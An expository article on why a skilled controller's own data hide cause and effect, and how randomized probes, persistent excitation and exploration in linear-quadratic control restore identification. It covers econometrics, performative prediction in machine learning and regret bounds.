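# Can a Powerful Controller Recover Lost Information Through Deliberate Randomization?

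## Why a successful controller's own data stop showing cause and effect

A controller is an agent that chooses actions to steer a system and learns from the results. It can be a machine, a firm or a government, such as a heating system that adjusts its own settings, a platform whose AI decides which videos people see, or a central bank that sets interest rates. To steer well, a controller has to know what its actions do. Its own record of past actions and outcomes is often good enough for learning this if the controller is clumsy, but can be close to useless if it is skilled. A skilled controller acts in response to conditions that also affect the outcome, and the more exactly it responds, the harder it is to separate the effect of its action from the effect of those conditions.

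The usual remedy is to act at random some of the time. A heated room illustrates the problem that this randomness would have to fix.

### A room that stays at the right temperature

Suppose a room's temperature follows the equation y = d + 2u, where y is how many degrees the room is above the temperature its occupants want (negative if below), d is what y would be with no heating or cooling, and u is the heating (negative for cooling). Each unit of heating warms the room by two degrees. The controller measures d and sets u = −d/2, which keeps y at zero every day. When the weather alone would leave the room 10 degrees too cold, the heating runs at 5, and when it would leave the room 4 degrees too cold, the heating runs at 2.

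An analyst who has the log but doesn't know the equation sees the heating go up and down while the temperature stays constant, so neither the heating nor the weather appears to affect the temperature. An analyst who believed this might switch the heating off to save fuel, and the room would become very cold in the next frost.

Regression, the standard statistical method for estimating how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome, cannot separate the effects of weather and heating in this log, even when it considers both together. Because d equals −2u every day, any pair of effects fits perfectly if a unit of heating counts for twice as much as a degree of weather. The true pair, 1 for weather and 2 for heating, fits, but so do 0 and 0, 5 and 10, and even −1 and −2, which would mean that heating cools the room. A million more days of the same log would not rule out any of these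 pairs. The log lacks identification, the property that unlimited data of the given kind would determine the effect uniquely. Data are called endogenous when, as here, the controller's own decisions have made its actions and the conditions around them move together.

A badly calibrated controller has the same problem. If it sets u = −0.4d, it heats too little, and the log shows the room getting half a degree colder for each extra unit of heating. If it sets u = −0.6d, it heats too much, and the log shows the room getting a third of a degree warmer per unit. The true effect in both cases is two degrees of warming per unit, but the log doesn't show this because heating still varies in exact proportion to the weather.

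Endogenous data are still good for forecasting what will happen if nobody changes the rule. The statistician George Box, in *Use and Abuse of Regression* (1966), distinguished this passive prediction from active interference. He described a chemical plant whose operators raise the pressure whenever they see frothing. If whatever causes the froth also lowers the yield, high pressure will appear alongside poor yields in the plant's records, even if pressure itself doesn't lower the yield. A manager could use those records to predict tomorrow's yield, but would be unwise to use them to choose a new pressure.

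### How economists found the problem

Economists encountered this problem when they tried to judge whether governments steady their economies. In 1963 John Kareken and Robert Solow, criticising Milton Friedman, pointed out that if monetary policy were perfectly successful, changes in money would show no correlation with the level of economic activity. British economists had a similar dispute about public spending, which Peston (1972) tried to settle with a small model in *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments*.

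In that model, a target Z, say national output measured as a deviation from its average, follows Zₜ = aZₜ₋₁ + Uₜ₋₁ + ceₜ₋₁ + eₜ, where U is the government's instrument, say its spending, and e is an unpredictable random shock. The government's best policy is Uₜ = −(a + c)Zₜ, which cancels everything predictable and leaves output equal to the latest shock. Spending is then perfectly correlated with output in the same period but uncorrelated with output one period later, when the spending takes effect.

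Suppose a = 0.8 and c = 0.5. With no policy, the variance of output is about 5.7. The best rule reduces it to 1, and the correlation between spending and the output it affects is then zero. A government that reacts too weakly, with U = −0.8Z, gets a variance of 1.25 and a correlation of −0.4, as if spending shrank the economy. A government that reacts too strongly, with U = −1.6Z, also gets a variance of 1.25, but with a correlation of +0.4. The two policies work equally well, yet their correlations have opposite signs. Peston concluded that the correlation does not show whether a policy works.

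This point is now usually called "Friedman's thermostat", after an image Friedman used in *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003) to praise the US Federal Reserve. He wrote that before the mid-1980s inflation had moved like the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and afterwards like that of a room with a reasonably good one. The Fed had held money growth to 3.2% a year while velocity (roughly, how fast money changes hands) was rising, then let it rise to 7.5% when velocity fell. Inflation stayed fairly low and stable throughout. Someone who looked naively at those figures would conclude that money growth has little to do with inflation, the opposite of what Friedman believed.

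The economist Nick Rowe connected the image to the older argument in a blog post that The American Prospect quoted at length. Rowe imagines a passenger who knows nothing about cars watching a skilled driver hold a steady speed over hilly country. The passenger sees the pedal move and the road rise and fall while the speed stays constant, and infers that neither pedals nor hills affect speed.

### Predictions that change what they predict

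The controller in these examples does not affect the weather, but in social settings the controller often changes the conditions too, sometimes merely by making a prediction. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and then appears wrong because the measures worked. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) discusses some US school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, the pupils graduate and the predictor looks inaccurate, much as successful control hid cause and effect in the heated room.

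A 2023 survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, also titled *Performative Prediction*, traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, partly answered him by showing that if outcomes respond to forecasts continuously, without jumps, at least one forecast will still come true after publication.

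Machine learning took up the problem much later. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when acting on it influences the outcome. In their example, a bank judges an applicant risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Each model θ the bank might deploy produces its own distribution of data, D(θ). The bank doesn't know the whole map from models to distributions, and sees only the distribution produced by the model it is using.

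Firms usually respond to shifting data by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the latest data. But the previous model has already influenced those data. Retraining may settle at what Perdomo and colleagues call a stable point, a model that best fits the data produced by its own deployment. An optimal point is the model with the smallest loss once deployed, counting the changes it causes. The two can differ even in an example as simple as a biased coin.

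Let a feature X be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let the outcome be "yes" with probability ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the strength of the feature's own influence and ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. The model predicts a probability of ½ + θX, and its loss is the squared error. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, a bank that starts from θ = 0 and repeatedly retrains gets 0.2, then 0.25, then about 0.263, and settles at μ/(1 − ε), roughly 0.267. At that point, when X is +1, the model predicts "yes" with 76.7% probability and the outcome is "yes" 76.7% of the time, so the data give the bank no reason to change the model. Yet the loss is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4, where it is 0.170, compared with 0.179 at the stable point. When X is +1, the optimal model predicts 90% but the outcome is "yes" only 80% of the time. It is miscalibrated, but its exaggerated predictions push outcomes towards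 the extremes, where they are easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. A bank can check that its model is at a stable point using only current data. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the bank could check that its model is optimal only by comparing every possible model on the data that each would produce, and it doesn't have that data for models it hasn't deployed.

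The gap between the stable model and the optimal one is small in the coin example, but it can be large. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point near the optimum if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond only mildly to the choice of model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the stable model is arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, and others in which methods for finding a stable point end up at the worst model available.

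The thermostat and the bank both lack overlap, the condition that every relevant action has some chance of being taken in every relevant situation. The thermostat used many levels of heating, but always the same level in the same weather, while the bank has used only one model.

### What imperfect control leaves behind

Real controllers are rarely as good as the one in the heated room, and their failures provide useful evidence. Suppose the heating can't go above 5 units. On a day when the weather would leave the unheated room 14 degrees too cold, the room ends up 4 degrees below target, and on a day when it would leave it 20 degrees too cold, the room ends up 10 below. Because the heating is stuck at its maximum on both days, the analyst can see that each extra degree of cold from the weather lowers the indoor temperature by one degree. On milder days, each unit of heating must therefore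 have added two degrees to keep the room on target. (This assumes that heating and weather work the same way in extreme cold.) Rowe makes the same point about a driver who floors the pedal on a steep hill and still loses speed.

Delay helps in a similar way. A controller that receives weather data a day late will sometimes heat too little on a cold day and too much on a warm one, so u no longer varies exactly with d.

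Sources disagree about whether a controller's errors help reveal cause and effect. Rowe denies that watching an unskilled driver would help the passenger. The blog post *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) works through the algebra of a home thermostat and finds that sloppy control does help, because a regression on outdoor temperature and heating then recovers both effects. The disagreement is mostly due to considering different kinds of error. A driver who always underestimates hills makes an error that depends on the hill, like the controller that set u = −0.4d, and the passenger learns nothing from it. Random slips of the hand produce exogenous variation, meaning differences in action that do not depend on the conditions that also affect the outcome. Most unskilled drivers presumably make both kinds of error, so Rowe's claim is too strong, at least for a passenger who also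 records the hills.

Greater capability tends to remove all of this. A bigger boiler keeps the heating from hitting its limit, a faster sensor removes the delay, and a steadier hand prevents the slips. Monetary policy may be a real example. *Macroeconomic Shocks and Their Propagation* (Ramey, 2016) reviews attempts to measure the effects of interest rates from "shocks", policy moves that do not respond to the state of the economy. In data from 1969 to 1996, a rise of one percentage point in the Fed's main rate lowers industrial production by about 2% after 18 months. Many of the methods behind such estimates fail on later data. Ramey thinks the most likely reason is that the Fed now acts more systematically, so true shocks have become rare, which is good for the economy but makes the effects of policy harder to estimate. The structure of the economy may also have changed, and Ramey acknowledges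 that there is too little data to say much with certainty.

Ramey also suspects that much of what economists still call shocks reflects the Fed's superior information. This is a worse problem than a shortage of shocks. If a controller departs from its visible rule because it has seen something the analyst hasn't, the departure looks random but is actually another response to conditions.

### Variation on purpose

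If accidental variation is disappearing, a controller can try to create variation on purpose. A probe is a deliberate departure from the action the controller thinks best, made in order to learn. Rowe, in a post that the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read* excerpted, recommends something like this to a person who doesn't know which way to turn a steering wheel: find a wide open field, make a random turn and see what happens. Because the turn is random, it can't be a hidden response to the road.

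Most controllers have no separate place to experiment. Box (1957) noted that the conditions that give the best yield in a laboratory may be disappointing in a full-sized plant, so the search for better ones has to take place in the plant itself. He argued that factories should be run to produce information as well as product. A controller's exploration budget is the share of decisions, or the amount of loss, that it sets aside for probes. It can use that budget to vary its actions a little everywhere or to keep a randomized holdout, a group chosen by lot that is exempt from the usual policy and serves as a comparison. For example, a school district could withhold the extra help from some struggling pupils, picked at random.

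Whether random probes restore what a powerful controller needs to know depends partly on which quantities they can recover. Small random changes to the heating would reveal what a little more heating does, but not what happens to the pipes if someone turns it off for the winter. Probes can also do harm, which for the school district includes pupils who fail to graduate. What the controller learns may not stay true for long. The basic theory of performative prediction assumes that the same model always produces the same data, however often it has been deployed before, but people who remember the previous model may respond differently. Borrowers and taxpayers can also find out that they are part of an experiment, and may change their behavior once they do.

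## How random variation makes effects measurable again

In the heated room, the controller set the heating to −d/2 every day, so nobody could separate the effect of the heating from that of the weather. Suppose the controller now adds a small probe e from a random number generator, so that u = −d/2 + e. Suppose also that unmeasured noise w, such as people opening windows, affects the temperature, so that y = d + 2u + w. Let the variance be 4 for the weather, 1 for the noise and only 0.01 for the probe, which therefore typically shifts the heating by about a tenth of a unit.

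Substituting the rule into the equation gives y = 2e + w. The heating still cancels the weather, which leaves twice the probe plus the noise. Regressing temperature on total heating still shows almost no effect, because 1.00 of the heating's variance of 1.01 is response to the weather, which is uncorrelated with temperature. The estimated slope is 0.02/1.01, or about 0.02 degrees per unit. Regressing temperature on e alone gives 2, the true effect.

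The probe works because the generator's output is independent of everything else that affects the room's temperature. On average, periods with a high e have the same weather, the same number of open windows and the same unrecorded conditions as periods with a low e. Any difference in temperature between them can therefore only come from the probe or from chance, and the contribution of chance shrinks as the number of periods grows. After 10,000 periods the standard error is √(1/(10,000 × 0.01)) = 0.1, so the analyst can estimate that the effect is between roughly 1.8 and 2.2. Collecting that many periods takes 27 years if the controller sets the heating once a day, but ten weeks if it does so every ten minutes. The probe raises the variance of the room's temperature only from 1 to 1.04.

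An analyst who has the weather records doesn't need a record of e. Regressing temperature on weather and total heating, which failed on the old log, now gives coefficients of 1 and 2. Other pairs, such as 0 and 0 or 5 and 10, no longer fit because the weather no longer fully determines the heating.

A controller that also responds to the indoor temperature may partly undo its own probes. If it cancels half of each probe, each unit of e changes the heating by half a unit and the temperature by one degree, so the ratio of temperature change to heating change is still 2. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, describes this as a standard way to study a machine while its controller is running.

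### When each applicant can get only one prediction

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, apply similar reasoning to predictions, such as those of a lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk. They want to know E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)], the average outcome for applicants with features x if someone sets their prediction to ŷ. Here X is what the lender knows about an applicant, Ŷ is the predicted risk and Y is the outcome. The "do" is needed because past applicants received high predictions for looking risky, so their average outcome mixes the effect of the prediction with the reasons for it. A lender that knew this quantity could test a new model before deploying it, by working out what would happen to each applicant at the new prediction.

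Without random variation, the lender can only forecast outcomes from features, and that forecast becomes inaccurate when the model changes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues quantify this error in a simple case, where the outcome is some function of the features plus αŶ, and α is the strength of the prediction's influence. They prove upper and lower bounds on the extra loss when a forecast fitted under the old model is used under the new one. For squared error, the bounds coincide at α² times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. If α is 0.5 and the new model rates every applicant 10 points safer, the old forecast of defaults is 5 points too high. The extra loss is zero only if predictions have no influence or the models agree, so a lender that has reached a stable point by retraining sees no error.

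Recording the predictions is necessary, but it isn't enough if the model is deterministic. Every applicant with features x then has the same prediction, so a formula that ignores predictions and attributes the outcome entirely to the features fits the data as well as the true one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated this case using census data on incomes and an artificial prediction effect. The model they fitted to 200,000 records, with the predictions included, put all its weight on the predictions. Under a new predictor, it did worse than a model fitted without the predictions.

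These data lack overlap. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) defines overlap as p(u | z) > 0 for every action u and possible situation z, where p is a probability density. A weaker condition is enough for a lender that only wants to compare two models. For each applicant, the old model must have had some chance of making every prediction the new model might make.

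If the lender adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which can take any value, to each prediction, the lender can identify the effect from the data for every possible new model. If the noise is at most 5 points, the lender can identify it only for models whose predictions stay within 5 points of the old model's. In the census simulation, even small amounts of noise closed the gap entirely. But the simulation was an easy test, because it had plenty of data and its outcomes came from exactly the kind of equation the analysis assumed.

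Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose randomizing predictions during the collection of training data, before any model exists. A coin flip gives each case a prediction of 0 or 1, and a standard significance test compares the outcomes of the two groups. Comparing cases by an expert's own predictions would not isolate the effect of the prediction, because whatever the expert saw in the case may also affect its outcome. The method assumes that predictions affect everyone alike. If a prediction helped half the cases and harmed the other half equally, the two groups would look the same. The test can also miss weak effects if too few predictions are randomized.

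Even a good trial measures the effect of only the model in use at the time. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, point out that repeating a trial after every retraining is often infeasible. They instead use the old trial to put bounds on the new model's effect. To do this, they have to assume, among other things, that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one, all else being equal.

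### Deterministic predictions that still reveal their effect

Random predictions would mean random interest rates, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation is an obstacle to this. They identify two kinds of deterministic model that can still reveal the effect of predictions under certain assumptions.

Effects can also be measured when a model sorts people into categories. Suppose a lender charges a high rate below a credit score of 600 and a low rate above it. Applicants at 599 and 601 are nearly identical, so if everything else that affects repayment changes smoothly around the cutoff, a jump in repayment at 600 must come from the rate. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. To estimate the effect for applicants at 450 or 750, the analyst must also assume that the effects of features and predictions add up, so that a lower rate helps everyone equally.

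The other is an overparameterized model, meaning one more complex than the process it predicts. Suppose the outcome is x + 2ŷ and the lender's model is ŷ = x² + x. The data then follow 3x + 2x². An analyst who knows that the features' own effect is a straight line can attribute all the curvature to the prediction. This gives the correct effect of 2 for the prediction and leaves the correct slope of 1 for the features. But if the features' own effect were really x + 0.5x², the data would follow 3x + 2.5x², and the same analyst would get 2.5 for the prediction. The fit would still be perfect, so it would not reveal the error. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect such mismatches in complexity to be common because modern models are so large, but nobody can check whether they are right using data from a single deterministic model. They recommend using such estimates for small changes to a model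 and being cautious about large ones.

An outsider who can't randomize, such as a regulator studying a video platform, may be able to use shocks from elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues treat the platform as a controller whose recommendations depend on what users have just watched and on its own earlier recommendations. A jump in the price of Bitcoin might send users to cryptocurrency videos, and the platform would then change what it recommends. One shock is generally not enough, because it changes viewing and recommendations together. Shocks in two successive periods are enough if the platform is responsive, because the earlier shock also affects today's recommendations through yesterday's. This assumes that the shocks are independent and that anything important from the distant past also shows up in recent data.

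### A lottery among refused applicants

Refusing a loan leaves a lender with less evidence than charging a high rate, because the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Suppose a lender would normally refuse 1,000 applicants but lends to 50 of them chosen at random, and 10 of the 50 default. Each of the 1,000 had a 5% chance of selection, so each borrower represents 20 applicants. The lender estimates that 10 × 20 = 200 of the 1,000 would have defaulted, or 20%. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/50), about 5.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. The true rate is probably between 9% and 31%.

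This is a simple case of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. It weights each observed outcome by one over its probability of selection and adds up the results:

estimated total = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the selected units,

where yᵢ is the outcome of unit i and πᵢ is its chance of selection. A unit contributes yᵢ/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so on average it contributes exactly yᵢ. The lender doesn't need a theory of who defaults.

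The weights matter when applicants have different chances of approval. A cautious lender might randomly approve 40 of the 500 applicants who narrowly missed the cutoff and only 10 of the 500 who missed it badly. If 4 of the approved applicants in each group default, the raw default rate is 8 out of 50, or 16%. But each approved applicant represents 12.5 applicants in the first group and 50 in the second, so the weighted estimate is 50 + 200 = 250 defaults among all 1,000 applicants, or 25%.

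Applicants with a smaller chance of selection get a larger weight, so a single default among them can change the result more. If some applicants have no chance, the formula divides by zero. A lender that never lends to people who have been bankrupt can't learn from its other loans how those people would repay, unless it assumes that they resemble other borrowers. The lender also has to know the true probabilities, because the weights will be wrong if loan officers quietly replace lottery winners with applicants they like.

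### Whether the variation has to be random

An experimenter who knows a lot about the units might do better than a lottery. Kasy (2016), in *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize*, gives an example with four units whose known feature x is 0, 1, 2 and 3. The outcome is x, plus 1 if the unit gets the treatment, plus noise with a variance of 1. The experimenter estimates the effect by comparing the average outcomes of the treated and untreated units. Four ways of assigning the treatment give quite different errors:

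| How the experimenter assigns treatment | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Flip a coin for each unit, and start again if all four get the same result | 3.2 |
| Pick two of the four at random | 2.7 |
| Pair 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, and flip a coin within each pair | 1.5 |
| Treat 1 and 2 but not 0 and 3, or the reverse | 1.0 |

The last method does best because both groups then have an average x of 1.5. More generally, a lottery's expected error is an average over the assignments it might produce, so it can't be lower than the expected error of the best assignment. A Bayesian, who starts from explicit beliefs about how features affect outcomes, should therefore work out the best assignment and use it. Kasy still suggests a final coin flip to decide which group gets the treatment if manipulation is a worry. A World Bank blog post discussed Kasy's proposal alongside a similar one by Bertsimas,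 Johnson and Kallus.

Kasy's advice doesn't justify what the thermostat did, although both use a fixed rule to turn recorded conditions into actions. Kasy's design deliberately gives similar units different treatments, so that each treated unit has an untreated near neighbor, whereas the thermostat heats similar days similarly. Kasy proves that if the experimenter uses only recorded features, the assignment has no hidden link with the outcomes. This isn't enough to make the effect measurable, because it is also true of a thermostat that uses only recorded weather. Comparing neighbors also depends on similar units having similar outcomes, which Kasy assumes in the experimenter's starting beliefs.

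Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, agree that someone who fully trusts their own beliefs has no reason to randomize. But their experimenter also has to satisfy a skeptical audience, such as a drug regulator or a journal's referees, which can also represent the experimenter's own doubts. The experimenter puts weight λ on the quality of the final decision as judged by their own beliefs, and 1 − λ on its quality as judged by the beliefs of the harshest skeptic. Banerjee and colleagues assume that for any fixed assignment, some skeptic will think the untested combinations of person and treatment could change the decision, and that deciding without them means an expected loss of at least ξ.

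Under that assumption, a randomized trial with N participants comes within √(1/N) of the best possible decision, whichever skeptic is judging. Every fixed assignment falls short of the best decision by more than (1 − λ)ξ, however many people take part. With λ = ½ and ξ = 1/8 (a value from one of the paper's examples), randomizing is certain to be better with more than 256 participants.

Whether randomization protects against a critic depends on when the critic can object. In Kasy's worst case, the critic objects after the draw and can look for flaws in the particular list that came up, so randomization gives no protection. In Banerjee and colleagues' model, the critic has to judge the procedure before the draw. They concede that people who examine the list afterwards may well find something wrong with it, so the protection depends on getting agreement in advance.

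Kasy's argument is strongest when units are few and the experimenter understands them well. Early drug trials, for instance, often give a new compound to a few healthy volunteers without randomizing. Platforms and governments, however, usually have many units, and many outsiders doubt them. A lottery that outsiders can inspect also rules out hidden use of private information, which Ramey suspects in the Fed's case.

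The two approaches can also be combined. Banerjee and colleagues suggest drawing up to 100 random assignments (fewer if there are fewer than 100 participants) and using the one that best balances the groups. With 100 draws, there is a more than 99% chance that the chosen assignment is among the best-balanced 5% of all assignments. Drawing more assignments weakens the protection against skeptics, but only slowly.

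### Persistent excitation

Control engineers have studied a version of this problem since the 1970s under the name persistent excitation. MIT OpenCourseWare's *System Identification, Estimation, and Learning* (2006) defines a signal as persistently exciting of order n if no weighted sum of n successive values, with fixed weights that are not all zero, is always zero. The order must be at least the number of unknowns.

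Suppose a unit of heating warms the room by 2 degrees today, 1 degree tomorrow and half a degree the day after, because the walls hold heat. The controller adds a daily wave to its heating that repeats +1, 0, −1, 0. The heating added today is then always the opposite of the heating added two days ago. The analyst can find the 1-degree effect and the 1.5-degree difference between the other two effects, but can't find the 2 and the 0.5 separately. *Evaluating Time-Series Training Dataset through Lens of Spectrum* (2024) gives the general rule that one wave has order two and a sum of m waves has order 2m, where the order is the number of effects a signal can separate. Adding a wave of a different frequency would therefore be enough to find all three effects.

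*On Sufficient Richness for Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Borghesi, Baroncini and colleagues, 2025) gives the classical definition, which requires a minimum amount of variation in every direction within every time window of a certain length. A version that Willems and colleagues made famous in 2005 requires this variation only within one finite stretch of data. The classical version suits a controller whose surroundings may change, because that controller has to keep learning.

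Persistent excitation requires far less variation than overlap does. An engineer who assumes that the system is linear can estimate a few numbers from its response to small waves in the input, then use them to calculate the effect of any other input. The calculation depends on linearity, which may fail well outside the range of those waves.

Nonrandom variation can also work. Pelckmans (2010) notes that switching between different control rules can be enough. The two badly calibrated rules for the heated room, u = −0.4d and u = −0.6d, were each misleading alone. An analyst with logs from both would see that the temperature was 0.2d under the weaker rule and −0.2d under the stronger one. Only effects of 1 for the weather and 2 for the heating fit both results. But the variation must not coincide with anything else that affects the temperature. If the controller changed rules when the occupants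 went on holiday, or varied the heating in a 24-hour cycle, the analyst could confuse the heating's effect with that of the occupants or the sun. A random signal makes such coincidences unlikely, including ones nobody has thought of.

Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues find in *Identification and the information matrix* that the more complex the controller, the less outside excitation the data need, much as an overparameterized model can reveal the effect of its own predictions. Feedback doesn't always reduce accuracy, and Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1977) show in *Identification of processes in closed loop* that the best experiment may require it. But Enqvist warns that several standard methods give biased answers under feedback, because the controller's actions are correlated with past noise.

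Engineers use such probes on running industrial equipment. In Rivera's example, the equipment is a debutanizer, a refinery column that separates butane from heavier liquids. A small signal that jumps between two levels in a random-looking pattern shifts the set point for fuel gas while the controller keeps working. How much the engineers learn depends on the speed of the jumps. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, estimates improve fastest at the frequencies where the probe is strong compared with the noise. Turning the heating up and down every ten minutes, for example, would show how quickly the air in a room warms, but very little about how a week of extra heating affects the walls.

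## What exploration costs, and when the cost fades

The probes in the heated room raised the variance of its temperature from 1 to 1.04. That increase is small for one period, but if the controller never weakens its probes, the extra squared deviation from the target adds up to 400 over 10,000 periods and 40,000 over a million. A controller can usually do better by probing less as it learns, and sometimes it hardly needs to probe at all.

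Regret is the standard measure of the loss from having to learn. It is the total extra loss compared with an agent that knew the best policy from the start, including harm from probes and from acting on wrong estimates. If regret grows in proportion to time, the average regret per period stays the same, but if it grows more slowly, the average shrinks towards zero.

Much of the research on regret concerns controllers that use certainty equivalence, which means acting as if the current best estimate were correct. If such a controller estimates that a unit of heating adds 1.9 degrees, it plans with 1.9 and doesn't hedge against the real figure being 1.7 or 2.1.

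### The square-root law

The usual test case is linear-quadratic control. In its simplest form, the system follows xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ + wₜ, where x is the deviation from the target, u is the action and w is random noise. The cost in each period is x² + ru², where r is the weight given to control effort, such as fuel use. A controller that knew a and b would use the rule u = Kx, where K is a fixed number that depends on a, b and r. A controller that doesn't know them can estimate them, use the rule that would be best if the estimates were correct, and add a random probe with variance s to each action.

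Leaving out constants, the probes cost s per period, or Ts over T periods. They also reduce the squared error of the estimates to about 1/(Ts). A slightly wrong K costs an amount proportional to the square of the error, because the best K lies at the bottom of a smooth valley, where a small step to the side raises the cost very little. Wrong estimates therefore cost about 1/(Ts) per period, or 1/s in total, and

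regret ≈ 1/s + Ts.

This is smallest at s = 1/√T, where each term equals √T and the total is 2√T.

| Periods | Probe variance | Loss from wrong estimates | Loss from probes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

With the best choice of s, the cost per period falls from 0.02 over 10,000 periods to 0.002 over a million. The calculation is rough because it assumes the controller's estimates are as accurate at the start as at the end. Allowing for worse early estimates adds a factor that grows only as fast as the logarithm of T.

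Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that a certainty-equivalent controller with random probes can achieve √T regret, apart from logarithmic factors. The method doesn't require knowing T in advance if the variance of the probes shrinks as 1/√t, where t is the current period.

Their main step was to prove that the loss grows with the square of the estimation error. Dean and colleagues had designed an earlier controller to withstand errors in its model, but their bound on its loss was proportional to the error itself. With that bound, the best amount of exploration gives regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million periods, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. But the earlier controller has an advantage early on, because it is guaranteed to keep the system stable with much rougher estimates.

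In *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (linear-quadratic regulator), Simchowitz and Foster (2020) proved that for nearly any linear system and any learning method, there is a similar system on which the method's regret is at least of order √T. Some researchers had hoped for regret that grows only as a power of log T, since many simpler learning problems with similarly curved losses allow it, but this result rules that out in general.

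An example with a = 1, b = 2 and r = 1 illustrates their argument. The best rule for this system is u = −0.414x, which gives xₜ₊₁ = 0.17xₜ + wₜ. A system with a = 1.41 and b = 3 would produce exactly the same data under that rule, but its own best rule is u = −0.43x. A controller that always follows the first rule exactly can therefore never detect that it is in the second system. To do well in both, it has to depart from the first rule often enough to tell them apart, and those departures worsen its performance even if the first rule was right.

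More sophisticated exploration can't improve on this rate, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, although in some other learning problems simple random probing is exponentially worse than the best method. Simchowitz and Foster also found that regret grows in proportion to the number of separate actions and to the square root of the number of state variables.

### Ignorance that does no harm

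In the heated room, suppose the controller believed the effects of weather and heating were 5 and 10, when they are actually 1 and 2. It would still set the heating to −d/2, which is exactly right, because the ratio between the two effects is the same.

Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, study when this happens. They call a direction of error "invisible" if moving the model's parameters in that direction would not change the data the controller sees under the best rule. A direction is "harmless" if a small error in that direction doesn't make the resulting controller worse, to second order in the error. Controller identifiability holds if every invisible direction is harmless. The controller can then learn everything that affects its performance, even if it can't learn the whole system.

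Their scalar example is the equation above, xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + buₜ + wₜ, where a and b are unknown and nonzero. Under the rule u = Kx, the data reveal only the sum a + bK. Errors in the estimates of a and b therefore go undetected if the error in a plus K times the error in b is zero.

Suppose first that actions carry no penalty, so r = 0. The best rule then cancels the predictable part of x, so K = −a/b, which is −0.5 when a = 1 and b = 2. The invisible errors are those that multiply a and b by the same factor, such as estimating a = 0.5 and b = 1, or a = 1.5 and b = 3. These errors are harmless because they leave a/b at one half and so lead to the same rule. Controller identifiability holds even though no amount of data from the best rule would determine a or b separately.

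Now suppose that the controller is penalized for acting. The best rule no longer cancels x completely, because the penalty for the last bit of correction exceeds its benefit. The rule then depends on a and b separately, as in the pair of systems with best rules of −0.414 and −0.43. The invisible errors are no longer harmless, so controller identifiability fails. This is true for any positive penalty, however small.

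*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) introduced the condition two months earlier for systems in which every action is penalized. One of its examples has two state variables and a best rule of u = −0.3x₁. Suppose the action and x₁ both start to affect the second variable as well, and their effects on it cancel under the best rule. Then neither the data nor the best rule changes. Suppose instead that the action's effect on the first variable becomes 10% stronger, and more of x₁ carries over from one period to the next, so that these changes cancel. The data again stay the same, but the best rule moves to about u = −0.315x₁.

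Liu proved that this distinction determines how fast regret grows for a controller that starts with a nearly correct model. If controller identifiability fails, regret grows as √T. If it holds, regret grows as log T, or stays bounded when small departures from the starting model leave the best rule unchanged to first order.

The logarithm appears because the controller now learns what it needs from ordinary operation, without any probes. After t periods, the squared error in its rule is about 1/t, so the total loss over T periods is about 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T. That sum is roughly 10 after 10,000 periods and 14 after a million.

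Vignola and colleagues' controller starts with a rule known to keep the system stable and rough limits on the system's parameters, but it doesn't need a nearly correct model. It first adds random probes to the safe rule during a short warm-up whose length grows as log T. It then uses certainty equivalence without probes, updating its estimates at regular intervals. If an estimate implies an extreme rule, or the state becomes too large, it returns permanently to the safe rule. They prove that if controller identifiability holds, the expected regret is at most C log²(5T), where C depends on the system but not on T. Increasing T from 10,000 periods to a million roughly doubles this bound, while √T grows tenfold.

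A controller generally can't check the condition beforehand, because it depends on the true system, but partial knowledge of the system is sometimes enough to guarantee it. Vignola and colleagues simulate a cart that has to balance a pole, with no penalty on the force applied to the cart. The length of the pole determines how the effect of a push is divided between the cart and the pole. Knowing this length is enough to guarantee the condition, even if the controller doesn't know how strong the motor is. In 100 simulated runs of 700,000 steps each, the regret of a controller that knew the length grew slowly, in line with the theory, while the regret of one that didn't grew visibly faster. Vignola and colleagues chose the length of the warm-up by hand, because the values from their theory are very conservative.

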